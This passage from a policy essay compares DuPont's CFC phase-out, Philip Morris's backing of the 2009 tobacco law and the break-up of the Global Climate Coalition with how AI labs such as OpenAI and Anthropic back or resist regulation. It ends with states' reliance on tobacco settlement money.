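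That loss shaped what DuPont asked for afterwards. When the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses in 1980, DuPont helped found a lobby of CFC producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and argued that any further controls should be international. Official estimates of eventual ozone loss then fell from 16% to between 2% and 4%, which for a few years seemed to support delay. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, saying that customers would not pay more for a replacement while CFCs were on sale. *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace case study, attributes the decision to the election of Ronald Reagan, which removed the political pressure. The two explanations are compatible, because substitutes could not sell without regulation.

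In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that the expected growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the Alliance and then DuPont announced that they would support international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA had wanted a complete phase-out in ten.

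Early in 1988 a group of senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. The company replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions and that severe cutbacks would be "irresponsible". On March 15 an international panel of scientists, with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out the chemicals. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that the company gave no end date but hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years.

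### Why DuPont changed its mind

Maxwell and Briscoe favor a commercial explanation for DuPont's support for regulating CFCs. In 1985 DuPont held half of the American CFC market and 27% of the world's, but CFCs brought in about $600 million, or 2% of the company's sales. The aerosol ban had left the industry with idle capacity, and real prices had barely moved in a decade. According to Smith, the business earned an after-tax profit of about 3% of sales in the early 1980s, which on $600 million comes to roughly $18 million a year. The CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, and company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part, contrary to a popular story that DuPont acted because its patents were running out.

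The substitutes looked much more attractive. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and at five times the price, a fifth of the old volume would bring in the same revenue. Buyers had little reason to resist, because coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. The new chemicals were also hard to make, which kept out small producers. But nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal and cheap, and only governments could change that. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

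Profit does not explain the timing, however. DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. It then spent six years opposing further limits. In 1985 and 1986 the evidence and the political risk changed. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating, and both Steed and the Alliance's director believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. An American rule would have left DuPont's European rivals, ICI and Atochem, free to take its customers again, whereas a treaty would bind all three companies. DuPont's support for the protocol depended on assurances that it would give the Europeans no advantage.

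DuPont said it had simply followed the science. The best evidence for this is that within weeks in 1988 the company went from calling severe cuts irresponsible to promising a complete phase-out, and the main change in between was the panel's report. A DuPont witness told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial consequences during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe thought nobody needed to, because the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986.

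DuPont's later conduct fits the scientific account less well. Its own analysis showed that the Montreal treaty would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century. Yet in January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". The Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation, includes this prediction. In 1991, as its substitutes were coming to market, DuPont urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. It was still making some CFCs in 1995, saying that governments and customers had asked it to.

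Fear of lawsuits may also have mattered. DuPont had publicly promised to stop, and a company that broke such a promise while people developed skin cancer would look bad to a jury. But no patient could show that a particular manufacturer's CFCs had caused their tumor, so the threat was weaker than the one cigarette companies faced. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not list fear of lawsuits among the causes.

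The evidence best fits the view that the ozone hole and the prospect of an American rule made DuPont act when it did, and that substitutes made acting cheaper than fighting. Supporting the treaty was still a gamble, because DuPont did not yet have the substitutes ready. In 1988 the key replacements were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts DuPont's spending on substitutes at $70 million in the late 1970s, far more than the $3 million to $4 million a year in Smith's account. Both agree that serious spending came after the treaty. It exceeded $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, and by 1993 the total had passed $500 million, nearly 28 years of CFC profits at the early-1980s margin.

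The gamble paid off less than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of the remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits that scarcity brought to CFC makers and limited some of the replacements, which also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did.

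The treaty passes the first test, since it applied to every CFC plant DuPont owned in a member country. It gave developing countries extra time to comply, but it also left their small producers dependent on a few large firms, because rich countries refused to make those firms license their technology. DuPont expected to gain revenue overall. These answers suggest that its motive was profit from a substitute, along with some advantage over weaker rivals, but they do not rule out real concern among scientists such as Steed and McFarland.

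DuPont had two advantages that firms in other industries often lack. CFCs were only 2% of its sales, so it could bear to lose them, and it could sell the replacement. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the ozone treaty was a good model for climate change, where the costs would be concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a harder position than DuPont was, because advanced models are almost their whole business and neither has a safer product to sell instead.

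### Who knows whether a restriction is feasible

Smith noticed that DuPont's claims about substitutes changed with its strategy. While it opposed limits on CFCs, it said there were no effective alternatives for refrigeration and electronics. When it wanted a treaty, it said it had alternatives or could develop them. Once the treaty was in force and CFCs were still selling, it said some uses had no economic replacement yet. Falkner observed that the negotiators never seriously considered running their own research on substitutes. Governments could therefore hardly check DuPont's claims, and they learned what was technically possible from the companies that would have to do it.

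AI regulators face the same difficulty, and Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how companies use it in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024, they interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society about how the industry was influencing American policy. They counted a policy as regulatory capture only if it both harmed the public interest and resulted from industry influence.

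Experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions politicians consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They mentioned ordinary advocacy in 13, the funding of academics in 10, and the control of information, for instance by withholding details of how a model was trained, in 9. They named donations as an important channel in only 4. One expert said companies like to have their fights in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than officials do.

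The experts' main worry was that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, the kind of capture that Stigler described. One said that AI developers were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not made their products profitable. Another said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of computing already keeps most newcomers out. The first reason is weaker now that the labs have built large businesses.

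Wei and colleagues report the opinions of a small group of experts, and they deliberately interviewed nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not believe regulatory capture had already happened. Several gave reasons why a company might support regulation. One thought some firms really put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

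### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris began calling for federal regulation of cigarettes around 2000. In its planning, the company treated regulation partly as a way to look respectable and improve its position in court. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups supported it on principle, which made them the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act after Philip Morris's main brand.

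The law's details closely match Yandle's clues. Cigarettes on the market by February 15, 2007, could stay there, but the maker of a new one had to get the FDA's permission or show that the product was essentially the same as an old one. The law also tightened limits on advertising. Such limits do less harm to a company that already sells about half of the country's cigarettes than to a small one whose brands smokers don't know.

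The law did bind Philip Morris, which had to submit its ingredients to the FDA and pay the largest share of the agency's tobacco costs, because the fees depend on market share. It gave small manufacturers more time to meet some requirements but no general exemption. It probably had little effect on revenue, since cigarettes stayed legal and most customers were addicted. By these tests, Philip Morris seems to have been raising its rivals' costs and perhaps protecting itself from harsher rules.

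The 2009 Tobacco Control Act may have been worth passing even if Philip Morris backed it for commercial reasons. It gave the FDA powers that health groups had sought for years, and those groups may have judged that the powers justified giving Marlboro an advantage. DuPont's critics faced a similar choice over the Montreal Protocol in 1987. A company's self-interested support for a rule does harm only if it makes the rule worse than the one that would otherwise have passed.

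### Licences, audits and transparency

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license AI models above some level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. Critics, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the investor Marc Andreessen, accused the leading labs of seeking regulatory capture. LeCun and Andreessen had interests of their own, since Meta gave away its models for others to build on and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Wei and colleagues questioned whether such accusations are sincere when they come from companies that would benefit from having no rule.

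Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the general case against laws written for one technology. Drawing on Olson and Stigler, he argues that such laws tend to favor established companies, which are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rely instead on older law about fraud, injury and contracts. His argument is strongest against licensing, because an agency that can refuse or delay a licence controls who competes, and much weaker against a duty that applies only to the largest developers.

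Altman said that the licence should exempt small companies and open-source developers, so the burden would have fallen on the labs just behind the leaders as they reached the threshold. The cost of applying would hardly have mattered to them, since a $10 million compliance bill adds 1% to a billion-dollar training run, but a refusal could have kept them out. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". That reversal fits neither reading of his motive well, because he would not have given up the licence so quickly if he had thought it necessary for safety or valued it as a barrier to competitors. Supporting a law is easy when Congress is nowhere near passing it. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favor regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and OpenAI was already trying to soften the European Union's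 AI law in 2023.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which did become law. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns. The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. Anthropic said at the time that the leading labs already did much of what the bill required. This fits the expert's suspicion that companies were turning their own practices into law, but a sincere company would also want such a law if it feared that competitors would drop those practices to save time.

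A law like SB 53 still allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its own voluntary policy, dropping a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". DuPont's promise of the 1970s was similarly broad, and the company took 13 years to act on it. Companies judge for themselves when the conditions of their pledges have been met, and SB 53 mostly leaves that judgment to them.

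OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two further California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state. OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules that month, according to Reuters ("OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules"). The table applies the three tests to the lab that backed each proposal.

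| Proposal | Binds its backer? | Exempts small rivals? | Costs revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, 2023 | Yes, if the standards went beyond current practice | Yes, but not the next-largest labs | Possibly, through delayed releases |
| SB 53, 2025 | Weakly | Yes | Hardly at all |
| SB 813, as introduced | No, certification was voluntary | In effect, since nobody had to take part | No, and it could have reduced legal costs |
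| AB 1405, as introduced | Indirectly, through its auditors | Not applicable, since it regulated auditors | Hardly at all |
| National rules, 2026 | Depends on the standards | Depends on the threshold | Depends on which state laws they replace |

Nothing in the table resembles the Montreal Protocol, which required companies to stop making a product. The laws that labs have backed most firmly cost them little. The same labs have fought other laws, and Anthropic has spent money on elections, so endorsements are only part of a company's political record.

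The national rules are the hardest to judge because their effect depends on their content. A mandatory standard would restrain OpenAI more than current law does if it added to state laws, but could restrain it less if it preempted them, as the federal cigarette warning law of 1965 did for tobacco companies. DuPont, too, preferred one rule for all producers to a stricter one that applied only in the United States.

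### The 2026 calls to slow down

Also in September 2026, several people inside the labs called for much costlier restraints. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. He left before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Altman said he agreed about pacing the frontier, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival lab, posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported.

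Coxon's resignation is the clearest case of sincere concern, because he gave up money and had no product to promote. The executives' position is harder to read. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A lab that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time but need not delay any release. Slowing down would be a much larger sacrifice, and both men made it depend on what competitors did. A sincere executive who feared being overtaken would act this way, but so would one who wanted credit for caution without giving up much.

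A coordinated slowdown might benefit the leading labs. Each spends heavily on training largely because the others do, so an agreement to go slower would cut costs as well as delay revenue. It would also tend to preserve the labs' current ranking. Competitors that jointly limit how fast they improve their products behave somewhat like a cartel, which is one reason to prefer that a government set the pace.

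Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. His company, Meta, is trying to catch up with the leaders. It would have a better chance if only they slowed down, and would lose that chance if every company did, so his view matched Meta's interest as closely as Amodei's matched Anthropic's. But Zuckerberg also pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. By the third test, that delay was probably a bigger sacrifice for Meta than the promise to admit evaluators was for Anthropic.

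## How opposition coalitions break up: the fossil fuel industry

Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg argued about slowing AI in their own names, but companies that oppose a restriction often leave the argument to a joint lobby. Through the 1990s, much of American industry fought limits on greenhouse gases through the Global Climate Coalition. The coalition lost many of its best-known members between 1996 and 2000 and closed in January 2002. Environmentalists usually say that it collapsed because companies accepted the science and left. The coalition said that it closed because it had won. The two accounts have opposite implications for the fourth premise of the blocking argument, that an industry stays united against restraint.

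### Why rivals pool their opposition, and why they leave

In *Advocating inaction*, Brulle (2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax filings, membership lists, congressional testimony and interviews. He argues that such groups pool their members' money and information, and protect the industry's reputation by presenting it as a legitimate voice in politics. This protection matters especially to oil companies with filling stations, because drivers who dislike a company's politics can buy gasoline from a competitor.

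Joining cost very little. In 1994 a company paid between $2,500 and $10,000. Suppose a climate treaty would cost a carmaker $500 million. The highest fee would pay for itself if the company's membership cut the treaty's chances by 0.002 of a percentage point. In the symbols of Olson's theory, a firm gains from staying as long as

pᵢVᵢ > d + R,

where Vᵢ is what the firm would lose from the rule, pᵢ is the amount by which its own membership lowers the rule's chances, d is the dues and R is the harm to its reputation from being a known member.

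With dues this low, firms leave for other reasons. Campaigners and investors can raise R. A firm's loss Vᵢ shrinks, or becomes a gain, if it owns a business that would profit from the rule, such as a utility with nuclear plants as well as coal ones. pᵢ falls towards zero once the group has clearly won or lost. A firm that quits can also free ride, getting good publicity for leaving while still hoping to benefit if the remaining members win.

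### The Global Climate Coalition from 1989 to 1997

The National Association of Manufacturers started the coalition in June 1989 with 16 organizations. A year earlier, the climate scientist James Hansen had warned Congress about global warming, and the Montreal Protocol had recently imposed mandatory cuts on the makers of CFCs. The founders wanted to avoid similar cuts for carbon. DuPont had supported the ozone treaty, yet in July 1989 a DuPont representative delivered the coalition's first testimony to Congress, which called the evidence of harm from warming inconclusive.

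By June 1991 the coalition had 79 members. Electric utilities made up about 22% of its membership over the years, and coal, steel and rail companies another 22%. Oil and gas companies made up only 15%, although the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade group, represented all the major companies from the start. Brulle could not establish who held power inside the group.

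The coalition relied on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cuts would damage the economy, and poorer countries had to accept limits too. The first study it commissioned, in 1989, claimed that cutting emissions by 20% would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of its studies, later said that much of the cost of doing nothing had been deliberately left out of them. In 1992 the coalition lobbied against binding cuts in the United Nations climate treaty, and when the final treaty contained none, it urged the Senate to approve it. President Clinton's 1993 climate plan was also purely voluntary, and the coalition told its parent association that it had played a pivotal role.

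The coalition's scientific argument became harder to defend in December 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. That month the coalition's own scientists told it in an internal paper that nearly all the skeptics' scientific arguments were false. The coalition nevertheless joined critics in accusing Ben Santer, the lead author of the key chapter, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman defended him, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996. Brulle dates BP's departure from the coalition to that October.

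The coalition did much better when it argued about costs and fairness. In 1997 its chief executive met members of Congress every week, and the coalition helped Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel round up votes for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Senate passed it 95–0 in July. In September the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign, which exceeded the $8.3 million that the coalition recorded spending in its own accounts from 1994 to 2001. In December negotiators agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which required developed countries to cut emissions about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012. It exempted developing countries, which the Senate had opposed, and Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

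### The departures

Sources disagree about when BP left the Global Climate Coalition. edie's *The stage is set for US to resume leadership*, which retells the environmental writer Lester Brown's account, puts it in 1997, after BP's chairman said the company could no longer discount a link between greenhouse gases and climate change. In Brown's account, DuPont had already left, and Shell followed in 1998. Protesters had targeted Shell's membership at its May 1997 shareholder meeting, according to Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*.

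Most of the rest left within four months. Ford quit in December 1999 and DaimlerChrysler in January 2000, and by mid-March Texaco, General Motors and Southern Company, then the country's largest electric utility, had also left, according to Dunn's *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*. That left the coalition with no carmakers and only two oil producers. Dunn thought the departures might be the beginning of the end for the coalition.

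The companies gave different reasons for leaving. CorpWatch's *General Motors Quits Global Warming Lobby Group* reports that DaimlerChrysler cited possible evidence of warming, while Ford said that membership had become an obstacle to pursuing its environmental plans credibly. General Motors called its decision strategic. Brulle gives more weight to shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action. These explanations are compatible, because a company that wants to look credible on the environment is also more vulnerable to protesters.

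Few of the companies that left the coalition came out in favor of the Kyoto treaty. The environmental news site edie reported that Ford and DaimlerChrysler denied that leaving meant they supported legally binding limits. Texaco restated its opposition to Kyoto so firmly that the coalition's director publicly applauded it. BP moved furthest, later joining the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of companies whose draft legislation became the model for the Waxman-Markey bill.

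### Whether the departures ended the coalition

The order of events helps to separate the two explanations.

| Date | The coalition | American climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | BP leaves | The administration now supports binding limits |
| 1997 | Income peaks at $1.7 million | The Senate votes 95–0 in July, and negotiators agree the Kyoto Protocol in December |
| 1998 | Fundraising for a new campaign fails, and Shell leaves | Clinton does not send the treaty to the Senate |
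| December 1999 to March 2000 | Five large companies leave, and only trade associations remain | The treaty is still unratified |
| March 2001 | The coalition is still operating | President George W. Bush rejects the treaty |
| January 2002 | The coalition announces that it has disbanded | Bush is about to announce a policy based on new technology |

The coalition's income peaked after BP left, so that departure did no visible financial damage. Income collapsed in 1998, before the largest group of members left. A former coalition official told Brulle that most members trusted the Senate vote and the Republican majority to stop the treaty, and that for a new campaign "the appetite just wasn't there". The coalition's success had given its members less reason to fund it well before Ford or General Motors left.

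The claim of victory is a weaker explanation for the reorganization. The coalition dropped its company members in March 2000, the same month that General Motors left and ten months before Bush took office, when Vice President Al Gore, who supported the treaty, could still have won the election. The coalition described the change as part of a long-term effort to refocus the debate on policy. But having only trade associations as members also gave campaigners fewer brands to attack, while companies could still take part through their associations. Public pressure probably explains the reorganization, and the treaty's defeat explains why the coalition later closed.

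The two causes also reinforced each other. When members thought that the treaty had no chance of ratification, pᵢ was close to zero, and even modest embarrassment was enough reason to leave. If the Senate had been within a few votes of ratifying Kyoto, Texaco might have tolerated the protesters. Nobody can test that directly, but companies spent heavily when Waxman-Markey had a real chance of passing.

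SourceWatch's *Global Climate Coalition* reproduces the closing statement, in which the group said it "has served its purpose" and cited Bush's forthcoming policy. It is harder to establish that the coalition helped produce that policy. Talking points for a State Department meeting with the group in June 2001 included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". Brulle treats this as an acknowledgement that the coalition was effective. But the line was also a courtesy to visitors, and the administration had opposed climate regulation before it heard from them.

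### Opposition under other names

Brulle lists later groups, such as the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, that used the same methods. Spending rose far above that of the earlier coalition, which never spent much more than $2 million a year. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016) calculated in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* that companies spent over $1 billion lobbying on climate bills and issues between 2006 and 2009. Their total includes spending by supporters of climate rules, so it measures how much was at stake rather than the strength of the opposition alone.

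Some of the companies that had left were still paying to lobby. Southern Company spent an estimated $9 million on climate lobbying in 2014, according to the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Who's Lobbying Congress on Climate Change*. Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It’s Not Just Oil* (2019), a summary of another study by Brulle, names Southern among influential members of the wider network opposing climate action.

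The Tobacco Institute, by contrast, closed because the 1998 settlement forced its members to shut it while they still had a use for it. Nothing stopped the Global Climate Coalition's former members from joining the next group. A lobby's collapse is therefore weak evidence of what its members want unless one knows why it closed. If a company pays for lobbying in favor of a binding rule when the rule might pass, that is much better evidence that its interests have changed. BP came close to doing this in 2009, but Texaco never did while the coalition existed.

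### Assets that have no other use

Asset specificity, which helped explain why large refiners defended the lead limits, also helps explain why some companies never leave the opposition. Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, divide owners into those whose assets cause warming, such as oil fields, and those whose assets warming endangers, such as beach houses. Many owners hold both kinds, so an owner's position depends on the mix and on how cheaply the owner can change it.

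Suppose a carbon limit would halve the value of oil assets. An oil company with $10 billion in reserves, rigs and refineries can't use them for anything else, so it expects to lose $5 billion. A bank with $10 billion in oil shares might sell them at the first sign of the law and lose 5%, or $500 million, so it has much less reason to fight the limit. But as Colgan and his co-authors point out, the sale only passes the problem to the buyer, who then wants the shares to keep their value.

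The same comparison applies to AI. If a government capped the training of new models, a hyperscaler (a company that rents out computing from its very large data centers) could rent out its machines for other work. A frontier lab that had spent its money on preparing the next model could recover much less of that money.

In the theory, policy and interests change each other over time. A limit on emissions lowers the value of oil fields, which weakens their owners politically. Worse storms and droughts give property owners and insurers a reason to organize against those owners. Enough individual defections can change the position of a whole trade group or state. Colgan and colleagues saw early signs of this. Investors holding $22 trillion asked governments in 2017 to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement, and the utilities Exelon and Pacific Gas and Electric left the US Chamber of Commerce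 over its conduct on climate change.

Those signs have mostly not led to more. Reviewing the evidence, van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) write that banks and insurers still finance fossil fuels and have recently abandoned important decarbonization initiatives. Ski resorts have rarely become centers of climate activism, and highly exposed coastal states keep voting for parties that deny climate change. Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach consider the reason unclear. Free riding among coastal homeowners may be part of it. Insurers are better organized, but they can raise premiums or stop selling policies in dangerous areas, which may be cheaper than fighting the oil industry.

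### When a firm gains because its rival suffers more

A company can switch to supporting a rule, even without a new product to sell, if the rule hurts its competitors enough. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* models how much is enough, using two firms that sell the same good. Each firm has an amount F of "green capital", meaning anything that makes adjusting cheaper, such as newer machinery or access to clean power. A rule of strictness r adds r/F to the cost of each unit, so it adds less for a firm with more green capital.

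When both firms' costs go up, they produce less and the price rises. With the simple demand curve that Kennard uses, the price rises by a third of the two firms' added costs combined. If the rule adds $10 a unit to one firm's cost and $2.50 to the other's, the price rises by $12.50/3, or about $4.17. The cleaner firm earns $1.67 more on each unit and also sells more units, while its rival earns $5.83 less per unit. Now suppose that the cleaner firm's cost rises by $6.67. The price rises by $5.56, which is not enough to cover it. The firm loses money and opposes the rule, even though its rival is worse off. It gains only if

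r/Fⱼ > 2r/Fᵢ, or equivalently Fᵢ > 2Fⱼ,

so it needs more than twice its rival's green capital. If a foreign competitor that the rule does not reach enters the market, the threshold rises to three times.

The aluminum industry split over the Waxman-Markey climate bill. Alcoa, which had long-term hydroelectric contracts covering nearly 70% of its smelting, supported it. Noranda, whose smelter ran on electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. In Colorado, utilities including Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. Xcel then learned from experience that the rule burdened competitors with older gas plants more heavily, took market share from them, and backed a stricter rule in 2007. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling 2023) attributes changes of position like Xcel's to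 several rounds of policymaking, which a study of a single bill would miss.

Kennard also tested the idea on listed American companies. A company was more likely to lobby for Waxman-Markey and support it publicly if its competitors were in places that depended on coal. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' exposure was associated with a rate of support about 70% above the very low baseline. The company's own exposure made little difference. She calls the estimates purely correlational, and missing data left her with 2,722 companies for one measure and 531 for the other.

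Her model also predicts that companies that would gain from a rule fall silent when officials have no interest in passing it, while opponents keep paying to make sure it doesn't pass. Her example is the Bush administration's rejection of Kyoto, where she found no sign of significant pressure from companies in favor of the treaty. An industry can therefore look united when a restriction is remote and divide once it becomes likely. The fourth premise of the blocking argument is most likely to hold for restrictions that no government is seriously considering.

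### Carbon interests in both parties

A coalition can also break up without weakening the opposition if its members have influence inside the parties. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger calls this the "double representation" of carbon polluters. *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (Chicago Policy Review, 2021), a summary of his book *Carbon Captured*, describes how climate policy divides workers in carbon-heavy industries from other workers, and carbon-heavy companies from other companies. Unions have their strongest ties to parties of the left and employers to parties of the right, so both sides contain people who would lose from a climate law, and a change of government replaces one set of opponents with another.

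Some senators had reason to resist climate limits even without pressure from a trade group, because their voters' jobs were at stake. Byrd, whose resolution did so much damage to Kyoto, was a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia. When supporters of a climate bill lobbied another Democrat, Evan Bayh of Indiana, in 2009 or 2010, he responded with a map of how much each state relied on coal for its electricity, according to an account that Kennard cites. In such cases, a split among companies does less to help restraint than it did with lead.

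### The industry's aims in 2025 and 2026

The American government has recently gone further than the Global Climate Coalition asked in its arguments about Kyoto. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, together with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Health and environmental groups filed one lawsuit and a coalition that includes 24 states filed another, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. *The Billion Dollar Deal* (2026), a staff report by Democrats on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, says that Donald Trump asked oil and gas executives for $1 billion at a fundraiser in April 2024 and that the industry gave hundreds of millions. It calls the rollbacks a payoff. The report is partisan, and an administration with Trump's views might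 have made many of the same changes for less money.

The fossil fuel industry has wanted to keep some rules. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), written for the campaigning website DeSmog, reports that oil and gas companies tried to weaken the reporting of methane leaks but save the federal emissions system, which they rely on. A company that has organized its record-keeping around one national system may prefer a lenient version of it to having no system.

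The industry's position is firmer on lawsuits. States, counties and cities are suing oil companies for the costs of climate change. *Trump and Republicans Join Big Oil's All-Out Push* (Drugmand, 2025) describes efforts by industry groups, Republican attorneys general, members of Congress and the president to stop the suits. *The Oil Industry Is Seeking Immunity* (2026), an opinion article in the Santa Barbara Independent, says that an API campaign has already won legal immunity in a few states, and that bills in both houses of Congress would extend it nationally. The gun industry obtained a similar federal law in 2005.

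The campaign for legal immunity is collective, which makes the positions of individual oil majors hard to determine. Colgan and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total together spent more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, although BP and Shell had left the Global Climate Coalition two decades earlier. ExxonMobil backed a carbon tax in 2017, which Colgan and colleagues interpret as an attempt to prevent costlier rules. A company that supports a tax in its own name would still benefit from any immunity its trade group won. Congress refused to give cigarette makers such immunity. If it grants oil companies immunity, they will escape the kind of threat that forced the tobacco industry to settle.

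## Governments that depend on a hazardous industry's money

A government may protect an industry that has never lobbied it because it needs the industry's money. The fifth premise of the blocking argument is that AI companies will receive this protection. The money can come from taxes or from the profits of companies the government owns. A government may also rely on an industry for jobs and growth, or fear that the industry's collapse would harm banks and pension funds. American states have relied on cigarette money since 1998, and a court case in 2003 tested how far they would go to keep it.

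### The Illinois judgment against Philip Morris

The 1998 settlement requires cigarette companies to pay the states every April. On March 21, 2003, Judge Nicholas Byron of Madison County, Illinois, ruled that Philip Morris had deceived smokers about its "light" cigarettes and awarded just over $10 billion in damages. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee payment if the appeal failed. Philip Morris's general counsel said the company was worth less than the bond, according to the Herald-Standard's *Multibillion-dollar lawsuit may spell delay in tobacco payments*. The company warned it might miss its next payment to the states, about $2.6 billion.

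On April 7, attorneys general from 37 states and territories asked Byron to set a lower bond. Many of them led offices that had sued the same company in the 1990s. Christine Gregoire, Washington's attorney general, said in a statement from her office that her aim was "not to bail out big tobacco" but to protect taxpayers. The attorneys general stressed in their brief that more than half of that year's settlement money was going to public health programs. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids replied in *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* that states had spent only 4% of it on preventing smoking. Both figures can be right, because health programs include medical care for the poor.

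Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion on April 14, and Philip Morris paid the states on time. An appeals court later restored the $12 billion figure, but the Illinois Supreme Court cut it almost in half again. The judges might have reduced the bond without the states' brief, since a bond that bankrupts a company also hurts the people who won the case. The attorneys general did not ask Byron to change the verdict, and they had threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment. The size of a state's stake also did not determine whether it joined the brief. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, but California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* lists it among the states that did not join.

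Some states had a further reason to keep Philip Morris solvent. They had raised immediate cash by selling bonds to be repaid from future settlement payments. Governments in 17 states had issued about $19 billion of these bonds by April 2003, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*. Investors hesitated after the Illinois ruling. Virginia canceled a $767 million sale, and the ruling put a planned $2.3 billion sale in California at risk, Governing's *The Drag On Tobacco Bonds* reported.

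### Why the states still discouraged smoking

The states kept adopting policies that reduced their own settlement income. Twenty-one raised tobacco taxes in 2002 alone. By 2014 cigarette sales were falling by 3% to 3.5% a year, almost twice as fast as the bond sellers had forecast. ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt* attributed the difference to smoking bans and large tax increases.

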